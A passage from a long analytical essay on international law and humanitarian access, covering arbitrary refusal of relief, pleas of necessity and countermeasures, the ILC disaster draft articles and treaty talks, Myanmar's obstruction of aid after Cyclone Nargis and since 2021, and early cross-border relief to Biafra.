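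The argument has some force, because the law of war generally binds both sides equally, and governments resent rules that seem to restrain only them. But it is not clear why a limit on a power should apply only if every party has that power. A ban on arbitrary refusal would naturally bind only the state if no one else can refuse. Deriving the ban from "shall" and "subject to" does not require it to bind both sides either. Vanhullebusch's doubts matter most for states that have not joined Protocol II, since the ban binds them only if it has become customary law.

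As of 2016, according to Akande and Gillard, no international or national tribunal, human rights mechanism or fact-finding body had addressed what makes a refusal arbitrary. Later rulings on Gaza have come close to doing so. In November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, finding no clear military need or other justification under humanitarian law for the restrictions on relief. Their finding resembles the test of necessity, but the judges had to decide only whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the two men had committed crimes. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of October 2025 concerned occupied territory, where the occupier has no discretion to refuse relief that people need, so the court did not have to define an arbitrary refusal by a sovereign government.

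In practice, the refusing government is usually the first to judge its own reasons, and its judgment is often final. Veerakatty says the law needs, among other developments, an independent international body to assess whether a refusal is arbitrary. Such a body could not open a border, but its finding would carry more weight with donors and neighbouring states than an agency's complaint.

### A wrongful refusal is still a refusal

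An arbitrary refusal is a wrong with legal consequences for the government, but international law does not treat it as void. Even if it did, an aid agency would still lack the consent it needs. Similarly, when a court quashes an official's unlawful denial of a building permit, the applicant does not get the permit; the official has to decide again. ELAC's guidance concludes that a state or international organisation that enters without consent violates the host's sovereignty even where the host has unlawfully impeded relief.

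According to ELAC, a government's silence in reply to an offer of aid counts as consent only in exceptional circumstances, such as when nobody can tell who represents the government. The law is unsettled on whether a government that knows about an operation and does nothing for some time has acquiesced in it. An agency that has worked openly for a year without protest can therefore argue that the government has acquiesced, but the argument may fail.

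A government that refuses arbitrarily incurs state responsibility, which means it must stop the violation and make reparation. Officials who use starvation as a weapon can face prosecution. The ICC's statute originally made this a war crime only in wars between states. In 2019 the court's members voted to extend the crime to civil wars, but the amendment applies only to states that ratify it.

The Security Council can also impose sanctions on people who obstruct aid. ELAC's two examples, as of 2016, are the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab and a militia commander in the Central African Republic, rather than ministers who had refused offers of relief. Al-Shabaab's obstruction appears to have been mainly diverting food aid and kidnapping aid workers, and the commander's mainly attacks on aid workers and looting of supplies.

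### Who may cross, and who may pay

A state or UN agency commits a wrong if it enters the host's territory or airspace without consent or a binding Security Council decision. UN agencies must also obey the UN's own rules, which may rule out excuses that a state could use.

The rules on sovereignty do not bind NGOs directly, but NGO staff normally have no immunity from prosecution under the host's criminal law. Syria made unlawful entry a crime in 2013, reportedly to deter foreign fighters, but ELAC's Syria analysis notes that the offence could also cover relief workers.

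ELAC concludes that a state may pay an NGO to do what the state may not do itself. It considers two ways in which the donor could be responsible. One is attribution, which makes a private body's conduct count as the state's own. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice set a very high threshold for this. Even a "preponderant or decisive" American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, and in planning their operations, did not make everything they did an act of the United States. A grant to a medical charity involves far less support, so it does not meet the threshold either.

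The other possible basis for holding the donor responsible is complicity. A state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an internationally wrongful act. This rule does not apply to a donor that funds an NGO, because an NGO is not a state and its crossing is not an internationally wrongful act. The funding may still break the host's domestic law, but foreign states and intergovernmental bodies are immune from the host's courts.

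A donor can lose this protection by instructing an NGO to cross on its behalf. The crossing then becomes the donor's own act and violates the host's sovereignty. The donor can avoid this by funding an organisation that has decided for itself to go, which also respects the principle that relief agencies should be independent.

The UN was more cautious than the law required. When the Security Council stopped authorizing the Al Yarubia crossing between Iraq and Syria in 2020, the UN stopped funding the NGOs that had worked through it and stopped coordinating relief in that part of Syria. Other donors kept funding NGOs there directly. ELAC notes that the conditions for holding an intergovernmental body responsible are stricter than those for a state, so the UN had less legal reason to withdraw than the governments that continued their funding. But it had political reasons to withdraw, because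 its agencies in Damascus depended on the Syrian government for visas and permits.

The *Nicaragua* judgment also contains the passage on strictly humanitarian aid that defenders of uninvited relief often cite. The court was considering money that the US Congress had set aside for "humanitarian assistance" to the contras, and it held that strictly humanitarian aid, given to all in need, is not "in any other way contrary to international law". But the court treated unauthorized entry as a separate wrong, so the passage supports those who fund impartial relief more than it supports a state that sends a convoy across a closed border.

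### The plea of necessity

A state that enters without consent may still be able to plead necessity as an excuse. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow this plea if breaking the rule was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of the wronged state.

ELAC's guidance applies these conditions to relief. Preventing imminent and severe suffering among civilians may count as an essential interest of the international community. The host's territorial integrity is also an essential interest, so much depends on how seriously the operation impairs it. An aircraft that drops food and leaves arguably does not impair it seriously, while an operation that takes control of territory, or helps to prevent the government from regaining control, arguably does. A plea of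 necessity cannot justify the threat or use of force, even to deliver relief.

The hardest requirement of necessity to satisfy is that there be no other way. A state cannot plead necessity if it could send the relief through an agency that the host has already admitted. Critics might also object that the state could have paid an NGO to cross, since that would not have violated international law. Necessity excuses a breach only while the peril lasts. The state may still owe compensation for any damage it causes, and the host does not have to accept further flights.

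These limits suit a single airdrop to a besieged town, but not the years-long supply line that people need when a long war cuts them off.

### The plea of countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's violation, to make that state comply. For example, a state might suspend a trade agreement until the other side releases seized property. To justify delivering relief without consent, a foreign state would argue that it may infringe the host's territorial sovereignty because the host is unlawfully keeping food from its people.

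Ordinarily only an injured state may take countermeasures, and when a government starves its own citizens, there may be no injured state. ELAC's guidance answers this objection with third-party countermeasures. Some obligations, including those of humanitarian law, are owed to the international community as a whole, so any state might be entitled to respond to their breach. Dawidowicz's book on the subject describes such measures as increasingly common but legally uncertain. A Chatham House paper on cyber operations (2024) describes a safer option, in which third states help an injured state take its own countermeasures as long as their help is otherwise lawful, but this is little use when no state has been injured.

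A further problem is that a countermeasure must aim to induce the offending government to comply, but a foreign convoy does the government's job for it and may reduce the pressure to comply. ELAC answers that an operation meets this condition if it is really meant to end the violation, is temporary, and stops once the government lets relief in.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the same guidance's definition of a relief operation as one whose sole purpose is to assist civilians in need. If a state describes its convoy as a means of pressure on the government, it gives the convoy a second purpose, and the government could reply that the convoy no longer qualifies as relief. A state that wants to use countermeasures might do better to freeze the government's assets than to use a relief convoy.

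A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the violation and may not involve force. Because territorial integrity is so basic to statehood, ELAC would accept infringing it only in the most extreme cases, where obstructing relief is a particularly serious breach with severe consequences for the people cut off.

ELAC concludes that states and international organisations may "exceptionally" run temporary operations to bring life-saving supplies to people in extreme need when no alternative exists. Just Security says the *Oxford Guidance* could have gone further, and notes how often the word "arguably" appears in the guidance's discussion of necessity. The ICRC finds no general right of access after an unlawful refusal, and says only that humanitarian law does not prohibit impartial relief operations.

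The exception is very narrow in practice. In 2022, after eleven years of war in which the Syrian government had repeatedly obstructed relief, ELAC judged that the circumstances that could excuse an unauthorized operation by a state or the UN did not arise in Syria.

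## The duty to seek and accept help after disasters

A government at war may refuse a food convoy because the food might reach enemy soldiers or the convoy might obstruct an offensive, and the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols can permit refusal on such grounds. Those treaties do not apply to a flood or an earthquake in peacetime, when most military reasons for refusing help are also absent. The host government remains sovereign, but it also has human rights obligations to the people on its territory.

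States have agreed on far less law for earthquakes than for wars, although one might expect stricter rules on admitting relief in peacetime. The International Court of Justice hinted at this in its 1949 judgment on the minefield in Albanian waters, which refers to "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war".

### Disaster law before 2000

The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) cites older texts that covered disaster assistance only in part. Some treaties dealt with a single hazard, such as nuclear accidents, or a single type of equipment, such as telecommunications in the Tampere Convention of 1998. Others covered one region, such as the Americas or the Black Sea. The Tampere Convention required the consent of the state that had requested help, but it did not oblige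 any state to request it.

The general principles appeared in non-binding texts. In 1988 and 1990 the UN General Assembly called the abandonment of disaster victims without aid a threat to life and an offence to human dignity. Its 1991 resolution on humanitarian assistance, which is usually cited on the question of consent, covered disasters as well as wars. In 1989 the Institute of International Law resolved that states in distress would not arbitrarily refuse offers of food or medicine, although the English translation of the authoritative French text uses the weaker "should not".

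The nearest thing to a duty to ask for help came from human rights law. In 1999 the UN committee that monitors economic and social rights said that a government claiming it cannot feed its people for reasons beyond its control must prove that it sought international support and failed to get it. The committee was interpreting a general human rights treaty and did not say what governments should do in the first days after an earthquake.

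### The 2016 draft articles

In 2016 the International Law Commission adopted eighteen draft articles on disasters as a proposal to states. The Commission says they mix existing law with new rules. Article 3 defines a disaster as a calamitous event, or series of events, that seriously disrupts the functioning of society through widespread death, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage. This includes droughts as well as earthquakes, and disasters caused by people as well as natural ones.

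Article 10 gives the host government a duty to protect people and provide relief, along with the primary role in directing, controlling, coordinating and supervising that relief. The Commission avoided the word "responsibility" because its use in other contexts, presumably the responsibility to protect, might confuse readers.

Under Article 11, a government must seek outside help "to the extent that" a disaster manifestly exceeds its national capacity. A country with plenty of food but no equipment for lifting concrete, for example, must seek the equipment. The government judges its own capacity, but it must do so in good faith. The Commission chose "seek" over "request" because a request implies consent to whatever arrives, whereas seeking help leaves the government free to negotiate.

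Article 12 allows states, the UN and other organisations to offer help, and the commentary adds that an offer creates no obligation to accept it. A state that receives a specific request for help must consider it and reply quickly.

Under Article 13, outside help requires the host government's consent (paragraph 1), the government may not withhold consent arbitrarily (paragraph 2), and it must communicate its decision on an offer in good time whenever possible (paragraph 3). The words "whenever possible" excuse only a state that cannot form a view, for instance because it has no functioning government. The commentary treats silence beyond a reasonable time as a possible arbitrary refusal, which is especially important when people need urgent rescue.

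Article 11 requires a government to seek help only when a disaster *manifestly* exceeds national capacity. The commentary on Article 13 excuses a refusal on grounds of self-sufficiency only if the government is able and willing to respond adequately by itself. A government that is struggling but not obviously overwhelmed therefore need not ask for help, but it may be acting arbitrarily if it turns away a good offer.

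When a disaster strikes a country at war, Article 18 gives priority to international humanitarian law, and the draft articles apply to whatever that law does not cover. If floods cut the roads in Darfur during the current war, both sets of rules could apply to the same aid trucks.

### What governments object to

China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would change Article 11 so that a government "may" seek assistance, and would let that government decide whether the disaster exceeds its capacity. It would also delete the ban on arbitrary refusal. China argues that the ban is ambiguous, that other states could abuse it to interfere, and that it rests on non-binding texts with no support in universal treaties or state practice.

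China overstates the ambiguity when it says that the commentary does not explain how to identify an arbitrary refusal. The commentary describes three kinds of refusal that are not arbitrary. It also cites the three wartime tests from the *Oxford Guidance* as offering "valuable insights", though it does not adopt them as rules for disasters. China's objection about sources is stronger, because the International Law Commission relies mainly on resolutions, guiding principles and interpretations of the right to life, and cites no general disaster treaty in which states accepted the ban on arbitrary refusal.

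China accepts that a duty not to refuse aid arbitrarily in wartime is gaining international recognition, but it doubts that the duty can be extended to natural disasters. The distinction is odd as policy, since a government has more legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out of a battle than out of a flood. But the doubt is legally reasonable, because even a good analogy with wartime does not show that states have agreed to such a duty in disasters.

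Brazil's *Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* (2025) would delete Article 11 on the ground that it implies a right to provide aid and a matching obligation to accept it. The commentary denies any such right. But Brazil's objection has some basis, because a government that has admitted it is overwhelmed, as Article 11 requires, will find it hard to defend refusing the only suitable offer under Article 13.

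Brazil would replace the ban on arbitrary refusal with a requirement that governments "give due consideration" to their duty to protect people when they accept or refuse help. A government could probably satisfy this by discussing an offer before rejecting it. Brazil also wants all outside help to require a formal request as well as consent.

Other governments have raised similar concerns, many of which China cites in its footnotes. Russia saw the ban as a moral and political duty rather than a legal one. Iran called the standard subjective and open to political influence, and Algeria wanted the word "arbitrarily" removed. Malaysia and Ireland asked who would decide whether a refusal was arbitrary. This objection is the hardest to answer because a better definition would not resolve it. The draft articles do not create a body to judge refusals, and a court ruling years later would come too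 late to help people trapped in collapsed buildings.

In autumn 2025 the United States objected that it is unclear when the duty to seek help begins, and that the duty could give states different obligations according to their capacity. The second point is true, but it is hard to see how else the rule could work. If the duty ignored capacity, Japan and Haiti would both have to seek help after earthquakes of the same strength, even if Japan could cope alone.

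The United Kingdom once pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a refusal of aid is arbitrary. It now proposes no change to Article 11 or the ban on arbitrary refusal, but would add that failing to answer an offer in time may itself amount to arbitrary refusal. It also wants a government that is overwhelmed and has consented to aid to give relief "rapid and unimpeded passage", a phrase taken from the law of war.

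China and the United Kingdom also differ on disasters in wartime. China would exclude armed conflict and "situations related to armed conflict" from the definition of a disaster, so a government facing both an insurgency and a flood could argue that the treaty did not cover the flood. The United Kingdom would exclude armed conflict only "in itself", so an earthquake in a war zone would still count as a disaster.

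### The treaty negotiations in late 2026

In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the draft articles into a binding treaty by the end of 2027. The negotiating conference will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two further weeks in August if needed, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

The duty to seek help and the ban on arbitrary refusal are both still in the text for the Manila conference, but only because no one has started removing provisions. The text combines the Commission's articles with the amendments that governments have proposed, including proposals to delete these two rules. A preparatory committee met in New York from 31 August to 4 September to pass the text to the conference and discuss procedure, not to choose between rival versions. The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* lists 45 submissions from governments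 and the European Union, some of which sent more than one. Three more, including one from the United States, arrived after the committee met.

Syria's former government repeatedly obstructed relief during the civil war. Syria joined the talks for the first time at that meeting, according to *Syria joins UN talks on landmark disaster protection convention* (Alzuhairi, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency. It had already submitted written proposals.

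Negotiators will try to agree by consensus, according to UNDRR, the UN office for disaster risk reduction. This gives opponents of the two rules considerable leverage, since supporters may have to weaken the wording to keep them in the treaty. The rules could also survive as non-binding articles in a binding treaty, because the Assembly's mandate calls for a legally binding instrument "without prejudice to the legal effects of any particular provisions". If the ban on arbitrary refusal stays in, the choice between "shall" and "should" may matter as much as the meaning of "arbitrarily".

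### From request to departure

Whatever the delegates agree in Manila, a rescue team arriving in a foreign country will first have to deal with visa and customs officials. International disaster response law covers such entry procedures. Its best-known text is a set of 2007 guidelines by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). The guidelines are recommendations to governments about their domestic law, and their full title refers to the "facilitation and regulation" of foreign relief.

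Under the guidelines, a government should seek international or regional help if it determines that a disaster is more than the country can cope with. This wording falls between the positions in the treaty talks. The government decides whether it is overwhelmed, as China wants, but if it decides that it is, it "should" ask for help, which is stronger than China's "may" and weaker than the duty in Article 11. Under Article 14 of the draft treaty, a government that sets conditions on aid would also specify the scope and type of help it wants, so that it does not receive tents when it needs water pumps.

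For the later steps, the International Law Commission refers governments to the guidelines and to a related model law that the IFRC, the UN's humanitarian office and the Inter-Parliamentary Union drew up in 2013. The Commission's commentary on Article 15 describes the measures involved.

Governments can grant aircraft overflight and landing rights, and waive or speed up visas and work permits. Otherwise, relief workers may be held at the border during the days when they are most useful, or have to leave and re-enter the country repeatedly to avoid overstaying. The Red Cross federation was already complaining in 1975 that visas delayed its relief teams.

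Governments can waive or reduce customs duties and taxes on relief goods and equipment, including search dogs. They can also cut paperwork and inspections and temporarily recognise foreign vehicle registrations, and they may need to relax their rules on radio equipment.

Relief workers may receive privileges and immunities, and they need freedom of movement within the disaster area to carry out the work they agreed to do. They must still obey national law, and the host government must take appropriate steps to protect them.

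Some of these arrangements have to stay in place after the emergency so that a team can take its unused goods and equipment home. Under Article 17, either side may end the assistance at any time, but must give appropriate notice and consult the other. Brazil would add that the host government should do its best to provide a phase-out plan.

The IFRC (2026) drew on the guidelines when it proposed amendments to the treaty text. It has also produced a newer set on disaster risk governance, which an International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent recognised in October 2024.

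### When a capable state says no

Suppose an earthquake strikes a rich country that trains for earthquakes. Its own search teams reach every collapsed building in the capital within a day, its hospitals have spare beds, and its only usable runway is busy with domestic flights carrying blood and generators. Six governments offer rescue teams, and the country politely declines.

This refusal is not arbitrary. In its commentary on Article 13, the International Law Commission accepts that a government may refuse help if it is able and willing to respond adequately and effectively from its own resources. Article 14 also protects its right to reject help that is unnecessary or harmful, and six more aircraft on that runway might well be harmful. The Commission also observes that foreign help often makes a response faster and more extensive, even where the state is capable. The refusal might therefore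 lead to a few more deaths and still be lawful, because the domestic response only has to be adequate.

Now suppose that on the third day nobody has reached a mountain district where several villages have collapsed. The government's capacity has run out there, so under Article 11 it must seek help for the district, even if it can cope in the capital and everywhere else. If it has accepted enough teams from a neighbouring country to cover the district, it may still decline other offers. It may also prefer civilian rescuers to a foreign army's engineers. But if it has no other source of help and refuses a suitable, impartial team, the Commission would strongly infer that the refusal is arbitrary.

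The government's reasons for refusing could weaken its position. It might refuse because foreign rescuers would embarrass it before an election, or because the villagers belong to a minority it dislikes. It might give no reason. Or it might never formally refuse, but leave offers unanswered and fail to issue visas, as Myanmar's military government did for many relief workers after Cyclone Nargis in 2008.

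Outsiders can best judge whether a government that refuses aid is really coping by asking for evidence about particular places. If it is, it should be able to say which districts its teams have reached, what people there still need and when they will get it. An assurance that the country has enough rescuers is weaker evidence, because it can be true even if none have reached a particular village.

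As in wartime, even a plainly arbitrary refusal does not entitle a foreign team to enter the country. The draft articles require the host to protect relief workers only if they come with its consent, so an uninvited team would lack that protection.

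## How Myanmar blocked relief after Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis struck the Irrawaddy Delta, Myanmar's main rice-growing region, on the night of 2 May 2008 and reached Yangon, the largest city, by the next morning. It drove waves up to four metres high over villages of wood and bamboo, as far as 30 kilometres inland. By 24 June the official toll was 84,537 dead and 53,836 missing, with about 2.4 million people severely affected. These figures come from a joint assessment by the Tripartite Core Group, which Myanmar's government, the UN and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) set up to coordinate relief. Officials eventually counted all the missing as dead.

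The military government accepted planeloads of supplies from abroad but kept out most of the foreign specialists, helicopters and boats that could have taken the supplies into the delta.

### Three weeks in May

India's weather service sent Myanmar's government 41 warnings about the cyclone from 26 April, according to Altsean (2008), a network that campaigns on Myanmar. The government issued no general alert.

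On 5 May, UN staff in Yangon asked two ministries to let the UN coordinate foreign assistance and to relax visa and customs rules. The government put the dead at 10,000 that day and at 22,000 the next. Junk (2016) writes in *Testing Boundaries* that the government reluctantly asked for international help about three days after landfall, when it realised how bad the disaster was, but kept refusing visas to foreign staff. An anonymous source told IPS, a news agency, that senior officers had privately heard estimates as high as 300,000 dead and had kept outsiders away because the scale shocked them. No other evidence supports that account, and the figure is about twice the final toll.

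On 9 May the World Food Programme (WFP) suspended its airlift because officials had tried to take over its shipments. Later that day it reached an agreement to distribute its own food. According to Junk, the authorities seized two WFP air deliveries and deported a search-and-rescue team from Qatar. The authorities preferred Asian helpers, especially from ASEAN countries. Medical teams from Singapore reached the delta early, while an American disaster team waited in Bangkok for weeks, according to Human Rights Watch's *I Want to Help My Own People* (2010).

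On 10 May, while bodies were still in the delta's waterways, the government held a referendum on a new constitution in most of the country. Human Rights Watch blames the obstruction partly on the generals' obsession with security and control before the vote, and partly on incompetence and a lack of concern for the population.

The head of the US Pacific Command, Admiral Timothy Keating, flew to Yangon on 11 May and offered helicopters that would leave every evening, with Myanmar's soldiers on board if the government wished. Officials told him that only their highest leaders could approve this. On 12 May the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, publicly called the response "unacceptably slow". The country's ruler, Than Shwe, was not taking his calls. On 13 May new checkpoints outside Yangon began screening foreigners, and on 16 May the government said it was "not yet ready" to grant every visa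 request.

A French naval ship with 1,000 tons of supplies arrived offshore on 17 May, and a British frigate arrived on 18 May. Neither got permission to land anything, and the American ships left on 4 June after 15 failed requests. The French unloaded their cargo in Thailand, and aircraft could fly it into Myanmar from there. The government apparently objected to the warships more than to the supplies.

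The government also obstructed relief efforts by its own citizens. A leaflet told private donors to stop handing out goods along the roads and to give through official committees. *After the Storm*, a collection of testimony from the delta, describes officials blocking donors' cars from six in the morning and later arresting people on their way home. These donors needed no visas and posed no threat to sovereignty, so fear of foreign invasion cannot fully explain the restrictions.

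Ban visited in late May. At a donor conference in Yangon on 25 May, the government, the UN and ASEAN agreed to form the Tripartite Core Group, chaired by Myanmar's deputy foreign minister. Access to the delta then improved, although the government did not let UN agencies bring in helicopters until early June. The prime minister, Thein Sein, had already declared emergency relief finished when the UN and its partners had reached only about 25 percent of those affected, according to The Irrawaddy, a magazine run by Burmese exiles.

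### How many deaths the obstruction caused

Aid agencies feared that disease, hunger and dirty water would cause a second wave of deaths. In June 2008, UN agencies and private groups agreed that this had not happened, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Myanmar survivors avoid second wave of cyclone disaster*. The barriers to foreign aid did not appear to have measurably increased deaths from illness or lack of food. The government announced that a joint survey had found no deaths from lack of assistance after the cyclone, though this finding was preliminary.

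Human Rights Watch agrees that there was no second wave of deaths but concludes that the delays contributed to unnecessary deaths. A woman from Laputta township told its researchers that old people and children died in front of her while she was begging for food along the road, and that her village received no help for over a month. Her account is hard to reconcile with the government's claim of no deaths, but it does not establish how many of those people foreign aid would have reached in time.

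Both findings could be true, because a modest rise in deaths is hard to detect. If about 10 in every 1,000 people die in a normal year, a population of 2.4 million has about 2,000 deaths a month. A quick survey could easily miss several hundred extra deaths scattered across villages without reliable records.

For the joint survey, some 250 people visited 291 villages over ten days in June, mainly to find out what survivors needed. They found that 55 percent of households had food for a day or less, and that over 65 percent had had health problems in the previous 15 days. Government staff took part, which may have discouraged villagers from blaming officials for a death. The survey also has no answers from households in which everyone had died. The count of the missing adds further uncertainty because it could include people who survived the waves but died days later of thirst or untreated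 wounds.

The absence of a second wave of deaths does not mean that the obstruction was harmless. UNICEF's representative said people in the delta were used to cyclones and adapted quickly. Burmese volunteers, monks and the local staff of foreign charities also brought in aid, often despite the checkpoints. Without them, the same restrictions might have killed many more people.

The obstruction probably led to some deaths, but nobody can give a defensible number. Most of the victims died in the storm surge within hours, before any foreign team could have arrived. An earlier public warning might well have saved more of them than prompt visas would have. But officials debating intervention in mid-May could not know this, and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon was warning them of epidemics that could be far worse than the cyclone.

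### Kouchner's proposal to impose aid

On 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the Security Council authorize aid deliveries and impose them on Myanmar. Kouchner, a doctor, had long argued for a right to intervene on behalf of victims. He invoked the responsibility to protect (R2P), the 2005 commitment to protect populations from mass atrocities. Junk divides the governments and commentators who responded into three camps.

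Kouchner's camp argued that a government withholding aid after a disaster manifestly fails its people, so other states may step in, by force if necessary. Lloyd Axworthy, a former Canadian foreign minister, saw no moral difference between killing an innocent person with a machete and letting one die in a preventable epidemic. Supporters also pointed out that the commission that devised R2P in 2001 had listed natural catastrophes among its triggers. But states deliberately left disasters out of the 2005 text, so this history weakens Kouchner's argument at least as much as it supports it.

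Most Western governments wanted to put strong pressure on Myanmar without invoking R2P. Britain's UN ambassador said the doctrine did not cover natural disasters, although the British foreign secretary wanted to keep every UN instrument available, including military force. One possible legal route was through the Security Council, which had treated the humanitarian crisis in Rwanda in 1994 as a threat to peace in the region. A similar finding on Myanmar would have allowed the Council to impose binding measures without mentioning R2P.

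China, Russia, South Africa and several Asian states thought the region should handle the matter because the cyclone did not threaten international peace. China's representative compared Myanmar's response to France's handling of the 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people. The comparison missed Kouchner's point that Myanmar was refusing help, not merely failing to cope.

Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission behind R2P, made a narrower argument. He agreed that R2P did not cover natural disasters in general, but he saw at least a prima facie case that the generals' refusal was itself a crime against humanity, which R2P does cover.

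Evans's argument fits the 2005 text better than Kouchner's, but it requires more proof. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows from a policy. A plan to let a disliked minority starve could qualify. Human Rights Watch mostly blames indifference, incompetence and fear of foreigners, which would be much harder to fit into that definition.

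France won little support. Even its president, Nicolas Sarkozy, did not publicly back Kouchner's demand. French diplomats settled for asking the Council for a briefing from the UN's relief chief, John Holmes, and a statement urging access. The Council granted the briefing but rejected the statement. In later UN debates, states cited Myanmar mainly as an example of how not to use R2P. Speakers mentioned it as "a model to be avoided", according to a summary of the International Law Commission's 2010 debate on its disaster articles.

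### Could outsiders have delivered the aid by force?

Keating offered to fly in about 250,000 pounds (113 tonnes) of supplies a day, which is less than 50 grams per person when shared among 2.4 million people. His estimate assumed that Myanmar would permit the flights, with Yangon airport as a base and helicopters that could land near survivors. If France and the United States had flown in uninvited, with or without the Council's approval, they could not have used the airport as a base, and their crews would have needed protection from Myanmar's army.

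Aircraft could have concentrated on places nobody else had reached. One village of 100 houses in Pyapon township was missing from the township map and from WFP's lists. A Myanmar army helicopter dropped water and biscuits there ten days after the storm, but effective help took nearly two months to arrive. Such drops keep people alive for a few days, but whoever sends them has to know where the villages are.

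Survivors also needed help that airdrops could not provide. Sea water had spoiled many of the ponds they drank from, and Médecins Sans Frontières complained that its water and sanitation specialists had visas but could not travel to the delta. A landing force could have brought in such specialists, but at the risk of a battle among the survivors. Holmes doubted that an invasion would help them. It would also have endangered the relief already under way, because local staff and volunteers depended on the army to let them through.

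A few airdrops to isolated villages would therefore have been much easier to justify than a landing. But even airdrops would have been hard to excuse under the plea of necessity once ASEAN began negotiating another way to deliver aid.

### Whether the threat helped ASEAN

Jürgen Haacke, a scholar whom Junk quotes, thinks that talk of the responsibility to protect (R2P) helped by increasing the pressure on the generals, and that it was crucial in pushing ASEAN to act as a go-between. But Thomas Matussek, Germany's UN ambassador at the time, told Junk that French rhetoric delayed aid by several weeks.

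Matussek's estimate looks too high, because the government was already holding up visas when Kouchner spoke and agreed to the Tripartite Core Group 18 days later. French threats may have prolonged the obstruction, but they did not start it. Haacke's claim is also hard to prove, because so much else happened in those weeks. China criticised Myanmar publicly for the first time, donors were offering money in return for access, and the referendum ended on 24 May, the day before the donor conference, with voting in the worst-hit townships. After that, a government that had wanted to keep foreigners away during the vote had less reason to exclude them.

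Human Rights Watch (2009) credits coordinated pressure from the UN, China, ASEAN, Japan, the United States and the European Union, which is probably closer to the truth than either account of France's role. Western threats may have made ASEAN's offer look safer. But ASEAN, unlike France, also offered an arrangement that the government still chaired and that let it present foreign relief as regional cooperation.

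The concession was limited. Guards still turned Western aid workers back at checkpoints, and nearly a month after the cyclone about a third of survivors had received no aid. Two years later, aid officials in Yangon praised the greater access to the delta but told Human Rights Watch that it had not extended to the rest of the country.

### Access since the 2021 coup

Myanmar's army seized full power again in February 2021, and the resistance grew into a nationwide war. When Cyclone Mocha hit Rakhine State in May 2023, the authorities let some relief through, then suspended travel permits for aid organisations there in June. They were more open after the earthquakes of March 2025, when the junta's leader appealed for foreign help. Aid groups reached 1.7 million people under temporary access arrangements in the hardest-hit areas, according to OCHA's *Myanmar Humanitarian Update No.51*. The military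 held Mandalay and the capital, Naypyidaw, where some of the worst damage occurred, so it had less to fear from admitting aid there than in rebel territory.

In October 2025, aid organisations rated access as extremely difficult in 127 of Myanmar's 330 townships. OCHA's *Myanmar Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan 2026* also counts more than a thousand incidents that obstructed aid in the year to October 2025. Military operations accounted for 57 percent of them, and travel permits, registration and visas for 25 percent. Government consent alone would therefore leave much of the country hard to reach. However, this count may miss agencies that no longer apply for permits because they expect a refusal.

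Local groups bring some aid across the borders without the government's permission. Progressive Voice (2026), a Myanmar advocacy organisation, wants donors to fund these groups directly because they bypass the military's blockades. Progressive Voice has a stake in the issue, but OCHA confirms that local responders lead relief in remote and contested areas. The groups' legal position is better than in many civil wars because Myanmar has not joined Protocol II, so lawyers who accept an armed group's consent as sufficient need to rely only on Common Article 3.

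Thailand has preferred to send aid through official channels. In March 2024 the Thai Red Cross sent a convoy across the border to the Myanmar Red Cross with the junta's agreement, which left the junta some control over who received the goods. Thailand's People's Party has since proposed a humanitarian corridor along the border, according to DVB, a Burmese broadcaster.

About 16.2 million people in Myanmar need aid in 2026. Relief organisations reached 1.6 million of them in the first three months, many only once, and by July had 43 percent of the $890 million they needed, according to OCHA's *Myanmar Humanitarian Update No. 52* (2026). Lack of money now limits aid, as does lack of access. Global Issues' *Myanmar* (2026) reports a UN finding that blockades and funding cuts have together damaged emergency health care. In late October, CNA's *Local aid groups in Myanmar step up to help vulnerable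 communities* (2026) described local organisations trying to fill the gaps.

The authorities obstruct those organisations too. During floods in the Sagaing Region, soldiers threatened local relief workers and stopped them at checkpoints, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Blocks Flood Relief Efforts in Conflict-Torn Sagaing Region*. Since November 2023, Sittwe has been the only township in Rakhine that UN agencies can reach directly with official permission. By September 2026 the authorities had banned direct donations there as well and required all aid to go through the government. They had similarly discouraged direct donations in the delta in 2008. About 53 monasteries in Sittwe were sheltering displaced people, and some had run short of food, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Regime Aid Restrictions Trigger Severe Food Crisis in Rakhine IDP Camps*. Most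 independent donors had stopped giving for fear of prosecution or reprisals.

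## Private agencies that cross without permission

Private agencies delivered relief without government consent long before local groups did so in Myanmar. The best-known early case is Biafra, the mainly Igbo south-east of Nigeria, which declared independence in May 1967. Nigeria's military government, led by General Yakubu Gowon, blockaded the region and went to war in July to win it back. Food ran short as refugees crowded into a shrinking territory. By January 1969 Biafra measured about 70 miles by 40 and had one working airstrip, at Uli, according to Kissinger's *U.S. Options in Biafra Relief* (1969), a staff survey for President Nixon.

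### The night flights to Uli

Church charities were the first to fly food into Biafra, some of it on planes that also carried weapons. The Nigerian government would not let Norwegian Church Relief supply Biafra and diverted one of its cargoes, so the charity put food into the spare space on an American gunrunner's aircraft. According to Pérouse de Montclos's *Humanitarian Aid and the Biafra War* (2009), the charity argued that it could break the blockade because the blockade was an illegitimate weapon. The Scandinavian churches later organised their own flights. They joined the Catholic relief network Caritas and other groups to form Joint Church Aid, a consortium of about thirty NGOs that flew from São Tomé, an island then under Portuguese rule.

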